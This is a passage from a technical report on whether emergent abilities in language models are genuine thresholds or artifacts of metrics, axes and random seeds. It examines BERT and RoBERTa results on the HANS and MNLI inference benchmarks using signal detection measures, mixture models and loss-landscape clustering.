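Berti and colleagues think the arithmetic results show less than Schaeffer and colleagues claimed. Some of the curves stay uneven under token edit distance. The metric is also a strange measure of arithmetic, because if the right answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. This second criticism is fair if the aim is to measure arithmetic skill, but Schaeffer and colleagues' objection concerns the error rate per token, for which a count of wrong tokens is the natural measure.

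Their complaint about the axis is stronger. The plots based on larger test sets have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to almost 100% looks like one more regular step, while on an ordinary axis it is a leap. But the formula *p*^*L* also predicts a leap. The logarithmic plot supports the claim that the rise could have been predicted from the smaller models, which is evidence against unpredictability but not against the sharpness of exact-match accuracy.

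In their survey, Berti and colleagues also consider the BIG-Bench analysis's threshold for emergence too high. They say the analysis divides the range of a curve by its typical step from one model to the next, and counts the curve as emergent only if the result is above 100. In their example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get (90 − 5)/10 = 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. They propose that results between 20 and 100 might count as well, but 8.5 is below that range too.

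Wei and colleagues had already tried metrics that give partial credit. On three tasks in which models write out an answer, the jump appeared under every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference answer. Berti and colleagues cite such cases as jumps under continuous metrics, but BLEU and ROUGE are not smooth either. BLEU multiplies the match rates for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score 0 because it contains no run of four. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both metrics fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. These tasks therefore don't settle whether the jumps came from the models or from the metrics.

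### A threshold that survives continuous metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for real thresholds. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted task scores against pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Scores for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curves, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a large one with the same loss.

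On eight of the twelve tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four tasks were exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and school mathematics problems in both languages. On these, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Another 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold as accuracy, then began to rise. The Brier score, where lower is better, did fall before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not the hidden progress on the task expected under the metric objection. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5,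 and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither uses the question, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability more evenly. Only scores below 0.75 show that a model uses the question, and the models reached such scores only after passing the threshold.

The average probability of the correct option does not have this weakness. When the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model whose output does not depend on the question averages exactly 25%, however it divides its probability among the letters.

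Du and colleagues apply the same correction to the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, as the low values suggest, the chance levels for their four tasks are 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than chance. The smooth curves for the smaller models would then show them becoming less overconfident, and would be little evidence of improvement at the tasks.

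Wei and colleagues had found something similar in an appendix. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss fell in small models while their accuracy stayed near chance. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, loss fell on both the right and wrong options, and the two losses separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. To see how both can fall together, suppose a small model gives one option a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01 on each of two questions, and favors the right option once. Its average loss is 2.31 on both the right options and the wrong ones. A larger model that gives every option 0.5 lowers both averages to 0.69, but still can't tell which option is right.

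To show that an ability was growing all along, a study must therefore find that the model was getting better at separating the correct answer from the wrong ones, not just that its loss on the correct answer was falling.

Du and colleagues' results also have limits. Scores climb gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The results are stronger evidence that the gains are unpredictable than that they are sharp, because in models with a loss above 2.2, neither accuracy nor the probability of the correct option shows that a rise is coming. The team checked continuous metrics on only two of the four tasks. The 2.2 threshold also depends on the training text and its tokenization, so it does not carry over to other models. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predict text equally well but differ greatly on later tasks after a shift in the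 data.

A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training data, loss roughly follows *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is and α is now positive. A task that needs a loss below η then needs at least *N*₀·(η − *L*∞)^(−1/α) parameters. This could account for the curves in Wei and colleagues' paper without that size being special, since the required size changes whenever the data or the training change.

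Other studies disagree about whether abilities emerge abruptly. Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work the survey describes, mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Their models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly with model size and with the proportion of biographies in the mixture, even when measured by loss. Sun and Wang (2025), also in the survey, compared thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling models with different training could produce a gradual curve if each family has its threshold at a different size. A third possibility is that individual training runs either succeed or fail, and that scale gradually changes the odds.

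### Why accuracy is hard to predict even when probabilities are smooth

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later worked with a larger team on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which examines why multiple-choice scores are much harder to forecast than pretraining loss. The paper argues that the difficulty arises because accuracy depends on how the correct option compares with a few specific wrong ones. Predicting accuracy therefore requires knowing how probability moves onto the correct option as models grow, and also how it moves among the wrong options.

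In another example with invented numbers, a question has three options. A small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.35 and 0.25, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.45 and the wrong ones 0.50 and 0.05. The larger model gives the correct option a higher probability, so its loss is lower, but it answers incorrectly.

This complicates the original objection, which offered continuous metrics as the route to predictable scaling. The probability of the correct option can change smoothly with scale while accuracy changes in ways that cannot be predicted from that probability alone. A surprising rise in accuracy also need not mean that the model has gained an ability, since probability may have moved from one strong wrong option to several weak ones. The problem disappears when there are only two options, because the probability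 of the correct option then determines that of the wrong one. But models fine-tuned on MNLI choose among three labels, so the problem could arise on HANS. The team measured how the probabilities of correct and incorrect options change together as compute increases, and suggested that it may be possible to find scaling laws for the incorrect options too.

### What a claimed threshold has to show

By 2026 the discussion had moved from whether jumps are real to what evidence would show that a given one is. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the series of models, the set of questions and the scoring rule as parts of any claim about emergence. Changing one of them changes the claim. Zhao wants a claimed jump to survive changes of metric, question group and prompt, and wants evidence of a mechanism inside the model. Zhao and Ren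 ask for continuous scores and internal measurements across both scales and seeds, with prompts and calibration controlled. Together with the earlier results, this gives a list of checks that one can apply to HANS:

1. The models should differ only in the quantity on the horizontal axis, and there should be enough of them near the rise to tell a bend from a steady climb.
2. The flat stretch should remain under a continuous metric. The baseline for that metric is the best score open to a model that ignores the question, as with the 0.75 for the Brier score.
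3. The metric should compare the correct answer with the wrong ones, since loss on the correct answer can fall while the model is still guessing.
4. The pattern should hold within groups of questions as well as in the average. On HANS the obvious groups are the two halves and the three heuristics.
5. Repeated runs with different seeds should show the rise at about the same place.
6. Other reasonable ways of setting the task should give the same result. For a prompted model this means prompts with and without solved examples. For a fine-tuned one, the training recipe plays a similar part.
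7. If the claim includes unpredictability, someone should have tried to forecast the rise from smaller models, using a suitable metric, and failed.
8. Something inside the model should change along with the score, and interfering with it should change the behaviour.

For the last and most demanding check, Zhao asks for an internal feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an experiment that removes the ability by disabling that feature or circuit, another that restores the ability by copying the relevant activity back in, and a simple mathematical model that predicts the threshold. Berti and colleagues, following an argument by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), also want the internal description to predict the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. They note that researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list in this way.

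A rise in accuracy could pass the first seven checks even if the model had not gained a new ability. The model might have had the necessary information for some time and only then begun to use it. This is a real possibility on HANS, because BERT did well after McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to its training data.

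## Would the rise on HANS disappear under a different metric or axis?

Part of the rise would disappear. The smaller BERT models appear to make large gains on non-entailed pairs, but most of these gains vanish under a measure that accounts for how often a model answers "entailment" overall. BERT-large and the RoBERTa models do get better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, and in RoBERTa-base this improvement begins before accuracy rises much. The choice of horizontal axis also heavily affects how sudden any of these rises looks.

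### Which parts of the objection apply

Schaeffer and colleagues gave several reasons why steady progress can look like a jump, and some of them don't apply to HANS. A HANS answer is a single label, so gains on separate tokens can't multiply into a sudden rise in accuracy.

HANS has 5,000 non-entailed pairs for each heuristic, so a small test set doesn't explain the rise either. Even the lowest score in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, 0.2% for BERT-tiny after one epoch, is about ten correct answers. But the 5,000 pairs come from only five templates, so a model's score would move by 20 points if it changed its answer on every pair from one template.

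The shortage of large models also applies to HANS, since there is no model between BERT-base and BERT-large. So does the problem of all-or-nothing scoring, because accuracy marks each answer as either right or wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists accuracy alongside exact match among the metrics that jump because they are not smooth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the objection is to unpredictability, not to the use of such metrics. If a continuous metric makes the same behaviour predictable, that reason for calling it emergent no longer holds. For HANS, the question is then whether something measurable in the weaker models was already changing in a way that predicted the later rise.

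### From margins to accuracy

The margin on a non-entailed pair is the higher of the "neutral" and "contradiction" scores minus the "entailment" score. The model is right when the margin is above zero.

Suppose the margins across a set of pairs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of pairs above zero is then

accuracy = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The table raises μ in equal steps, as if each row were the next larger model. Its last column gives the average loss in the narrow case, treating the margin as the difference between two label scores.

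| Mean margin μ | Accuracy, σ = 0.5 | Accuracy, σ = 2 | Average loss, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0% | 7% | 3.05 |
| −2 | 0% | 16% | 2.14 |
| −1 | 2% | 31% | 1.34 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 98% | 69% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 100% | 84% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 100% | 93% | 0.05 |

The underlying progress is the same in both accuracy columns. When the margins are tightly bunched, accuracy barely moves for three rows and then gains 96 points over the next two, whereas it climbs throughout when they are widely spread. Going from 10% to 90% accuracy requires μ to rise by about 2.6σ, which is 1.3 units in the narrow case and 5.1 in the wide one. Accuracy can also miss progress that shows up in the loss, which more than halves over the first three rows while accuracy in the narrow case gains two points.

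So a metric artifact is possible on HANS if σ is small compared with the improvement from one model to the next, but the HANS studies do not report σ. McCoy and colleagues remark that one label nearly always got more than half of the probability. This doesn't settle the question, because it would be true whether a model put 51% or 99% on the wrong label.

### Do HANS pairs have similar margins?

σ may be small because the pairs from one template share a sentence structure and differ mainly in their nouns and verbs. If a network processes "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The senators mentioned the artist" in almost the same way, the margins on the two pairs should be close and should cross zero at about the same point as models improve. Testing this hypothesis would require the margins on individual pairs.

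The available evidence is indirect. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) tracked which individual pairs models got right during training. On MNLI, changes on one pair were only weakly correlated with changes on others, whereas on HANS the correlations formed clear blocks that matched the templates.

They also trained each model with ten seeds and split the variance of its final accuracy into two parts. With *C*ᵢ equal to 1 if the model gets pair *i* right and 0 otherwise,

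Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²)·Σ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²)·Σ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all combinations of two different pairs. The first term is the variance that would remain if every pair changed independently. For BERT on MNLI, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.24 points, against 0.18 under independence. On HANS it was 1.51 points, against 0.10. HANS accuracy therefore varied between seeds about as much as it would on a test of 130 unrelated pairs, although HANS has 30,000.

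A small spread in the margins would make pairs move together like this, but so would any change that shifts all the margins in a template by the same amount. Such a change will flip a group of answers in the same direction, even if the margins are far apart.

Other results count against a single narrow bell curve. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times. Its average accuracy on the five non-entailed lexical-overlap templates was:

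| Template | Example of a wrong inference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", so "The presidents saw the tourists" | 45% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so "The doctors saw the manager" | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", so "The banker called the tourists" | 33% |
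| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist", so "The artist mentioned the senators" | 19% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers" | 1% |

The templates evidently lie at different distances from zero. If the spread within each template were small, accuracy on the whole half would rise in steps as one template after another crossed zero.

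The margins seem to vary noticeably even within a template. On the prepositional-phrase pairs, the 100 runs averaged 41% with a standard deviation of 18 points, and none scored above 76%. If the margins were almost identical, most runs would have scored close to 0% or 100%. Under the normal model, these figures imply that the spread within the template is roughly twice the typical shift between runs. That spread may still be small compared with the difference between BERT-base and BERT-large, which can't be estimated from these runs.

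### Leaning and discrimination

Margins on the non-entailed half can rise because a model gets better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs, or because it becomes more likely to answer "non-entailment" regardless of the pair. Du and colleagues found a similar problem with the Brier score, which improved in models that were still performing at chance.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, offers a way to separate the two. It places every pair on one scale according to how strongly the model favours "non-entailment". The entailed pairs form one bell curve on this scale and the non-entailed pairs another, and the model answers "non-entailment" above some cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If both curves have the same width, d′ follows from the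 two accuracies:

d′ = *z*(entailed accuracy) + *z*(non-entailed accuracy),

where *z* is the inverse of Φ. A model that ignores the sentences and answers "entailment" with probability *q* gets *z*(*q*) + *z*(1 − *q*) = 0 whatever *q* is, so zero is the right baseline. Half the difference between the two *z*-scores measures the leaning, with positive values meaning a leaning towards "entailment".

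Bandel and colleagues do not report d′, so the values below were calculated for this report from their published medians for the lexical-overlap pairs. Each cell gives the value after one epoch and then after six.

| Model | Non-entailed accuracy | d′ | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.2% → 2.7% | 0.21 → 0.05 | 3.0 → 2.0 |
| BERT-mini | 3.8% → 35.3% | −0.12 → −0.03 | 1.7 → 0.4 |
| BERT-medium | 13.4% → 33.7% | −0.09 → 0.13 | 1.1 → 0.5 |
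| BERT-base | 3.6% → 43.5% | 0.13 → 0.14 | 1.9 → 0.2 |
| BERT-large | 27.6% → 68.0% | 0.75 → 1.41 | 1.0 → 0.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9.7% → 76.8% | 1.21 → 2.79 | 1.9 → 0.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 81.4% → 92.4% | 3.77 → 4.08 | 1.0 → 0.6 |

BERT-base's unchanged d′ can be checked from its raw answer rates, without assuming normal distributions. After one epoch, BERT-base answers "non-entailment" on 3.6% of the non-entailed pairs and 2.7% of the entailed ones. After six epochs, it does so on 43.5% and 38.0%, so it still gives that answer almost as often on entailed pairs as on non-entailed ones.

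The metric objection does have some merit for RoBERTa-base. After one epoch, the model answers "non-entailment" on 9.7% of non-entailed pairs but only 0.6% of entailed pairs, about sixteen times as often where that answer is correct. It could already tell some of the pairs apart, even though its accuracy on the non-entailed half was still close to that of a model relying only on the overlap shortcut.

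The later gain is still more than a change in response bias. If d′ had stayed at 1.21, raising non-entailed accuracy to 76.8% would have lowered entailed accuracy to about 68%, but it stayed at 98%.

Across these five BERTs, the flat stretch followed by a rise with model size also remains when d′ replaces accuracy. After six epochs, d′ is at most 0.14 in the four smaller models and 1.41 in BERT-large, so the smaller models show no slow growth in d′ that was not visible in accuracy.

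How far a model leans toward one label also seems to vary a good deal independently of how well it tells the two labels apart. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 100 BERT-base models from McCoy and colleagues. For all three heuristics, models that did better on the non-entailed half tended to do worse on the entailed half. Differences in leaning would produce this pattern, whereas better discrimination would tend to raise both scores.

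To see what models do when the evidence is weak, Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had little confidence in the correct label. They damaged some of the content words by randomly inserting, deleting, swapping or substituting characters. Accuracy fell by 8 to 29 points on contradiction pairs but rose by 12 to 36 points on entailment pairs. Models apparently default to "entailment" when they are uncertain, even when the damage has reduced the word overlap.

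### How far to trust the d′ values

The published figures are medians over six runs, taken separately for the entailed and non-entailed halves of the test. The median run may differ between the halves, so a d′ calculated from the two medians may not describe any actual model. The paper's table also seems to swap the one-epoch HANS scores of BERT-mini and BERT-medium, because the changes it lists for them add up only if those scores are switched. This hardly affects d′, which is about −0.1 for both models.

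Percentages close to 0 or 100 make d′ imprecise. BERT-tiny's percentages after one epoch, rounded to one decimal place, are consistent with any d′ from 0 to about 0.5, so its apparent fall from 0.21 to 0.05 could be due to rounding alone.

A more serious problem is that d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width. A model that solved half the examples from one template and none from the other four would score 10% on the non-entailed half, almost the same as RoBERTa-base after one epoch. Its d′ of about 1.2 would reflect partial mastery of one sentence structure rather than a weak grasp of all five. Scores for each template would distinguish these possibilities, but Bandel and colleagues report only the totals.

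The result for BERT-base also depends on the training setup. In 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues, which used Google's original code and three epochs, BERT-base averaged 96% on entailed and 28% on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. That gives a d′ of about 1.2, close to what BERT-large reaches in the other study, so BERT-base can evidently learn to separate these pairs. The model size at which d′ starts to rise therefore shifts with the training code, as does the size at which accuracy jumps.

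### The horizontal axis

Bhargava and colleagues' averages from the standard training code show how much the choice of axis matters. The table divides the same HANS gains, in percentage points, by each of three measures of progress.

| Step | HANS gain | Per 100M parameters | Per doubling of parameters | Per point of MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny to BERT-medium | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
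| BERT-medium to BERT-base | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| BERT-base to BERT-large | 18.1 | 7.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

When HANS accuracy is plotted against the number of parameters, the last step is about three times as steep as the first, and few people would call the curve a threshold. The ratio is 35 on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, and more than 120 when HANS accuracy is plotted against MNLI accuracy.

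The bend doesn't always disappear on a plain axis, though. With Bhargava and colleagues' own training code, the curve on all three axes is steepest between BERT-medium and BERT-base, then flattens somewhat towards BERT-large. The steepest step is about 5, 20 and 27 times as steep as the one from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium.

Plotting HANS accuracy against MNLI accuracy exaggerates the rise because MNLI accuracy barely reflects the change that HANS measures. At the rate that McCoy and colleagues found in the training set, the MNLI development set of 9,815 pairs would contain only six or seven counterexamples to the lexical overlap rule. A model that went from getting all of them wrong to all of them right would gain less than 0.1 percentage points. The curve will therefore look nearly vertical wherever a model stops relying on the rule late in training, even if it does so slowly.

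The contrast is just as large within a single training run. RoBERTa-base's gain on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs works out at 13 points per epoch, or 56 points per point of MNLI accuracy. BERT-large gains 8 points per epoch, or 45 per point of MNLI accuracy. Measurements at only two stages can't show whether the change came suddenly in between. But for the five BERT models, Bandel and colleagues tracked reliance on the shortcut epoch by epoch and describe the improvement as gradual.

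Choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) by its MNLI accuracy also understates what BERT-base can do on HANS. When Zhou and colleagues instead chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on four fifths of HANS and tested it on the remaining fifth, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%. Part of this modest gain may come from having the same sentence structures in both parts, since they split HANS by sentence pair, not by template.

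Rescaling the vertical axis also changes how the models compare. Between the first and sixth epochs, accuracy on the non-entailed half rises by only 2.5 points for BERT-tiny and by 40 for BERT-large, but the gains in *z*-scores are almost the same, at 0.95 and 1.06. If σ stayed fixed, BERT-tiny's margins would have moved nearly as far as BERT-large's, but from so far below zero that few answers changed. Margins can thus shift a lot while accuracy stays nearly flat. In BERT-tiny, though, the shift is entirely in response bias, and d′ stays near zero.

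### Loss and label probabilities on HANS

A direct test would plot loss or label probabilities on HANS against model size. None of the HANS studies described above does this, and most report only accuracy.

The closest substitute comes from models that had not yet been fine-tuned. Bandel and colleagues took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and ranked them by the probability three GPT-2 models assigned them. They then measured BERT's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts words better, on the most and least probable fifths. On the improbable sentences, perplexity fell from 75.6 for BERT-tiny to 31.7, 16.0, 11.2 and 9.5 for BERT-large. The proportional gains shrink at every step, with no sudden improvement between BERT-base and BERT-large. Bandel and colleagues suggest that better prediction of rare sentences helps larger models learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict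 the shortcut. If so, the late rise on HANS may come from a quantity that improves smoothly, but these figures don't measure margins on HANS pairs.

Juneja and colleagues did measure loss on HANS, though only for BERT-base. From the 100 fine-tuned models they selected the five best and the five worst on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. They then blended the weights of two models at a time,

θ_α = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B,

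moving α from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, and tested each blend on 512 sampled pairs. Between two of the worst models, HANS loss dropped well below its level at either end. Accuracy did not consistently rise with it. Juneja and colleagues take this as a sign that the blends differ in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

Less confident errors are enough to lower the loss, as they were in the multiple-choice tests.

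Their measurements also cover only the non-entailed half, where loss has no useful baseline because a model that confidently answered "non-entailment" to everything would have a loss close to zero. Across both halves, the lowest loss a model can get while ignoring the sentences is ln 2, or about 0.69, by always giving each of the two labels 50%. A continuous metric for HANS would therefore have to include the entailed pairs. One option is the probability that a randomly chosen non-entailed pair gets a higher "non-entailment" score than a randomly chosen entailed pair. This probability is 50% for a model that cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart. It doesn't require the scores to follow bell curves, and it doesn't change when only the model's overall leaning toward one label changes.

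The weights of the 100 BERT-base models are public, so researchers could already calculate this score and the spread of margins within each template at that size. To test for a metric artifact across sizes, they would need the same measurements on BERT models from tiny to large, with several seeds per size and the same training code.

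## Do single models switch, or does the share of successful training runs grow?

Most published HANS scores are averages or medians over a few training runs that differ only in their seed. These scores can rise because every run improves, or because each run either fails or succeeds and more runs succeed as models grow. For models trained on all of MNLI, the results mostly fit the first explanation. Runs of the same model differ a great deal, but they don't split into a group that has solved the test and a group that hasn't. The second explanation fits better when a model is given only a handful of examples.

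### A mixture of failures and successes

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many apparent thresholds come from a changing share of successful runs. Suppose that at some model size a share π of runs succeeds, with an average score *h*, and the rest fail, with an average score *l*. Then

mean = π·*h* + (1 − π)·*l*.

The table uses invented scores of 90% for every successful run and 5% for every failed one.

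| Share of successful runs (π) | Mean | Median | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 13.5% | 5% | 25.5 points |
| 0.3 | 30.5% | 5% | 39 points |
| 0.6 | 56% | 90% | 42 points |
| 0.95 | 86% | 90% | 18.5 points |

The mean climbs steadily, but the median jumps by 85 points as soon as more than half the runs succeed. Someone who trained one model per size would see a similar jump, at a size that depended partly on luck. Three runs per size would not reliably reveal the split between successful and failed runs either, because at π = 0.3 all three fail or all three succeed 37% of the time.

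This account conflicts with both sides of the dispute over emergent abilities. The jump from 5% to 90% is a real difference between models, so a continuous metric should not remove it. But some smaller models had already learned the task, so it becomes learnable at a smaller size than the one where a single curve jumps.

The last column makes the idea testable, because individual runs must lie very far apart if an average of 30% or 50% comes from a mixture like this one.

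### Hundreds of runs per size

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers and the layer width separately, and trained with 200 seeds at each size. At the smallest sizes, no run could handle the longer numbers. At larger sizes, some runs clustered at low scores and the others at high scores.

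The most common score jumped sharply at one model size. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly grew gradually, but successful runs appeared suddenly when models went from two layers to three. Zhao and colleagues interpret that step as the minimum capacity for the task. So their results include a threshold, but it is well below the size at which a typical run succeeds.

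They also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. For each answer they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged these values over the test. The runs still formed clusters under this continuous metric, though on a second task, counting, the failing cluster was more spread out.

The counting task also shows that using one run per size can mislead. Among 250 seeds, one produced a nearly straight scaling curve and another a sudden jump, even though the data and training settings were the same. Reusing a seed number at two sizes doesn't meaningfully link the two models, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

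Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for the MMLU exam questions, Zhao and colleagues started with the pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They describe 80 restarts per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for some runs.

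When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. At 10%, they split into a cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around or above 25%. The larger model already scored in that range consistently when MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001).

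This split mostly reflects whether models answer in the right format. A model that picks valid answer letters at random scores 25%, so the models near 0% were failing to give a valid answer. To reach the upper cluster, a model must learn to answer with a letter, and only scores clearly above 25% indicate recovered knowledge. The restarts share almost all their pretrained weights, so they may understate how much fully independent models would differ.

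Luck also affects when a model succeeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that single runs improve abruptly at random points in training, and that larger models succeed earlier and more often.

### A grammatical rule and its shortcut

The experiment closest to HANS concerns English questions. Speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving the main auxiliary verb, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

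Zhao and colleagues trained small language models on question pairs for which the grammatical rule and the shortcut give the same answer. The only hints about which rule to follow came from additional sentences that the models had to copy. Some of these had a clause embedded in the middle, which encourages the grammatical rule, and others had a simpler structure, which encourages the shortcut. The test used only sentences for which the two rules give different answers, so a model scores about 100% if it follows the grammatical rule and about 0% if it follows the shortcut.

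When the share of embedded sentences reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80%, but some of the 80 runs scored 0% and others 80 to 100%. Adding more embedded sentences did not remove the failures. Some runs still followed the crude rule even when every copied sentence favored the grammatical rule.

Model size had a less straightforward effect. With 90% embedded sentences, the scores of three-layer models formed a single peak around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models thus applied a rule more consistently, even when it was wrong. This does not match the simple mixture formula, in which larger models move from an existing low cluster to a high one.

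As in the HANS case, the training data barely distinguish a structural rule from a superficial one. An important difference is that these models started from random weights, whereas runs of BERT on MNLI all start from the same pretrained network.

### How the average can fall and then recover

A mixture can also produce U-shaped scaling. In this invented example, failed runs always score 5%, while successful runs improve at every size.

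| Size | Share of successful runs | Average of successful runs | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 85% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 90% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 95% | 77% |

The average falls and recovers only because success becomes rarer and then more common.

Zhao and colleagues trained models to count on sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested whether they could count through 60. In four-layer models, average accuracy fell and then rose as width increased. Among runs above 50% accuracy, the average kept improving with width, but the share of runs above that threshold fell and then recovered. Adding layers at a fixed width did not produce the U-shape. Zhao and colleagues suggest that U-shaped averages are an artifact of a changing success rate, but a single synthetic task can't show how often this explains the U-shapes found in large language models.

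### One hundred runs of BERT-base

The best evidence on how random seeds affect accuracy on HANS itself comes from the 100 BERT-base runs by McCoy and colleagues. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training pairs.

The runs were nearly interchangeable on MNLI, where their accuracies were between 83.6% and 84.8% and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. But on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

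That range might suggest that some runs had learned to use word order and others had not. The standard deviations suggest otherwise. If every run scored either the minimum *a* or the maximum *b*, then with a mean *m* the standard deviation would be

√((*b* − *m*)(*m* − *a*)).

The table compares this value with the one that McCoy and colleagues report.

| Non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs | Range | Mean | Standard deviation | Value with runs only at the two extremes |
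|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0–66% | 19% | 17 | 30 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4–76% | 41% | 18 | 36 |
| Relative clause | 9–67% | 33% | 14 | 29 |
| Conjunction | 12–72% | 45% | 15 | 30 |
| All five templates | 5–55% | 28% | 12 | 25 |

The reported standard deviations are about half what they would be if the runs formed two clean peaks at the extremes. (The fifth template, passives, never exceeded 4%.) Runs spread evenly between 5% and 55% would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, close to the 12 in the last row. This suggests a broad spread, with most runs using the overlap shortcut on some pairs and not on others, but the runs could also form two overlapping clusters that are closer together than the extremes.

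McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has low points at many different weight settings, which fit MNLI about equally well, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. They suggest that models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data covering more sentence structures, would reduce the variation between runs.

### Two regions of the loss surface

Juneja and colleagues looked for such low points by measuring the MNLI loss of the blends θ_α on the straight line between two models, A and B. The height of any barrier between the two models is

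max over α of [*L*(θ_α) − (α·*L*(θ_A) + (1 − α)·*L*(θ_B))],

the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses. If there is no barrier, the models lie in the same valley.

Juneja and colleagues found little or no barrier in MNLI loss when they blended the weights of two of the best HANS models, or of two of the worst. When they blended a good model with a bad one, the loss rose. They then defined the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, and used these distances to sort all 100 models into two clusters.

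The 12 models in the smaller cluster average 9.6% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, and the best scores about 16%. The other 88 average 30.1%. The clusters differ by only half a point on MNLI (83.9% and 84.4%). According to Juneja and colleagues, models in the small cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the large one take some account of structure. Models in the small cluster tend to do better on non-entailed constituent pairs, perhaps because they never learned the grammatical units that the constituent heuristic depends on.

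These clusters are real, but they explain only part of the variation. Putting them into the mixture formula gives

0.88 × 30.1% + 0.12 × 9.6% = 27.6%,

which matches the overall average of 28%. The difference between the cluster averages accounts for roughly 30% of the variance between runs, and the rest lies within the clusters. If every run landed in the better cluster, the average would rise by just 2.5 points. Even the better cluster is wrong on most of these pairs, so moving into it is not the same as solving the test. Juneja and colleagues also note that the relationship is continuous, with models near the boundary between the clusters behaving in intermediate ways.

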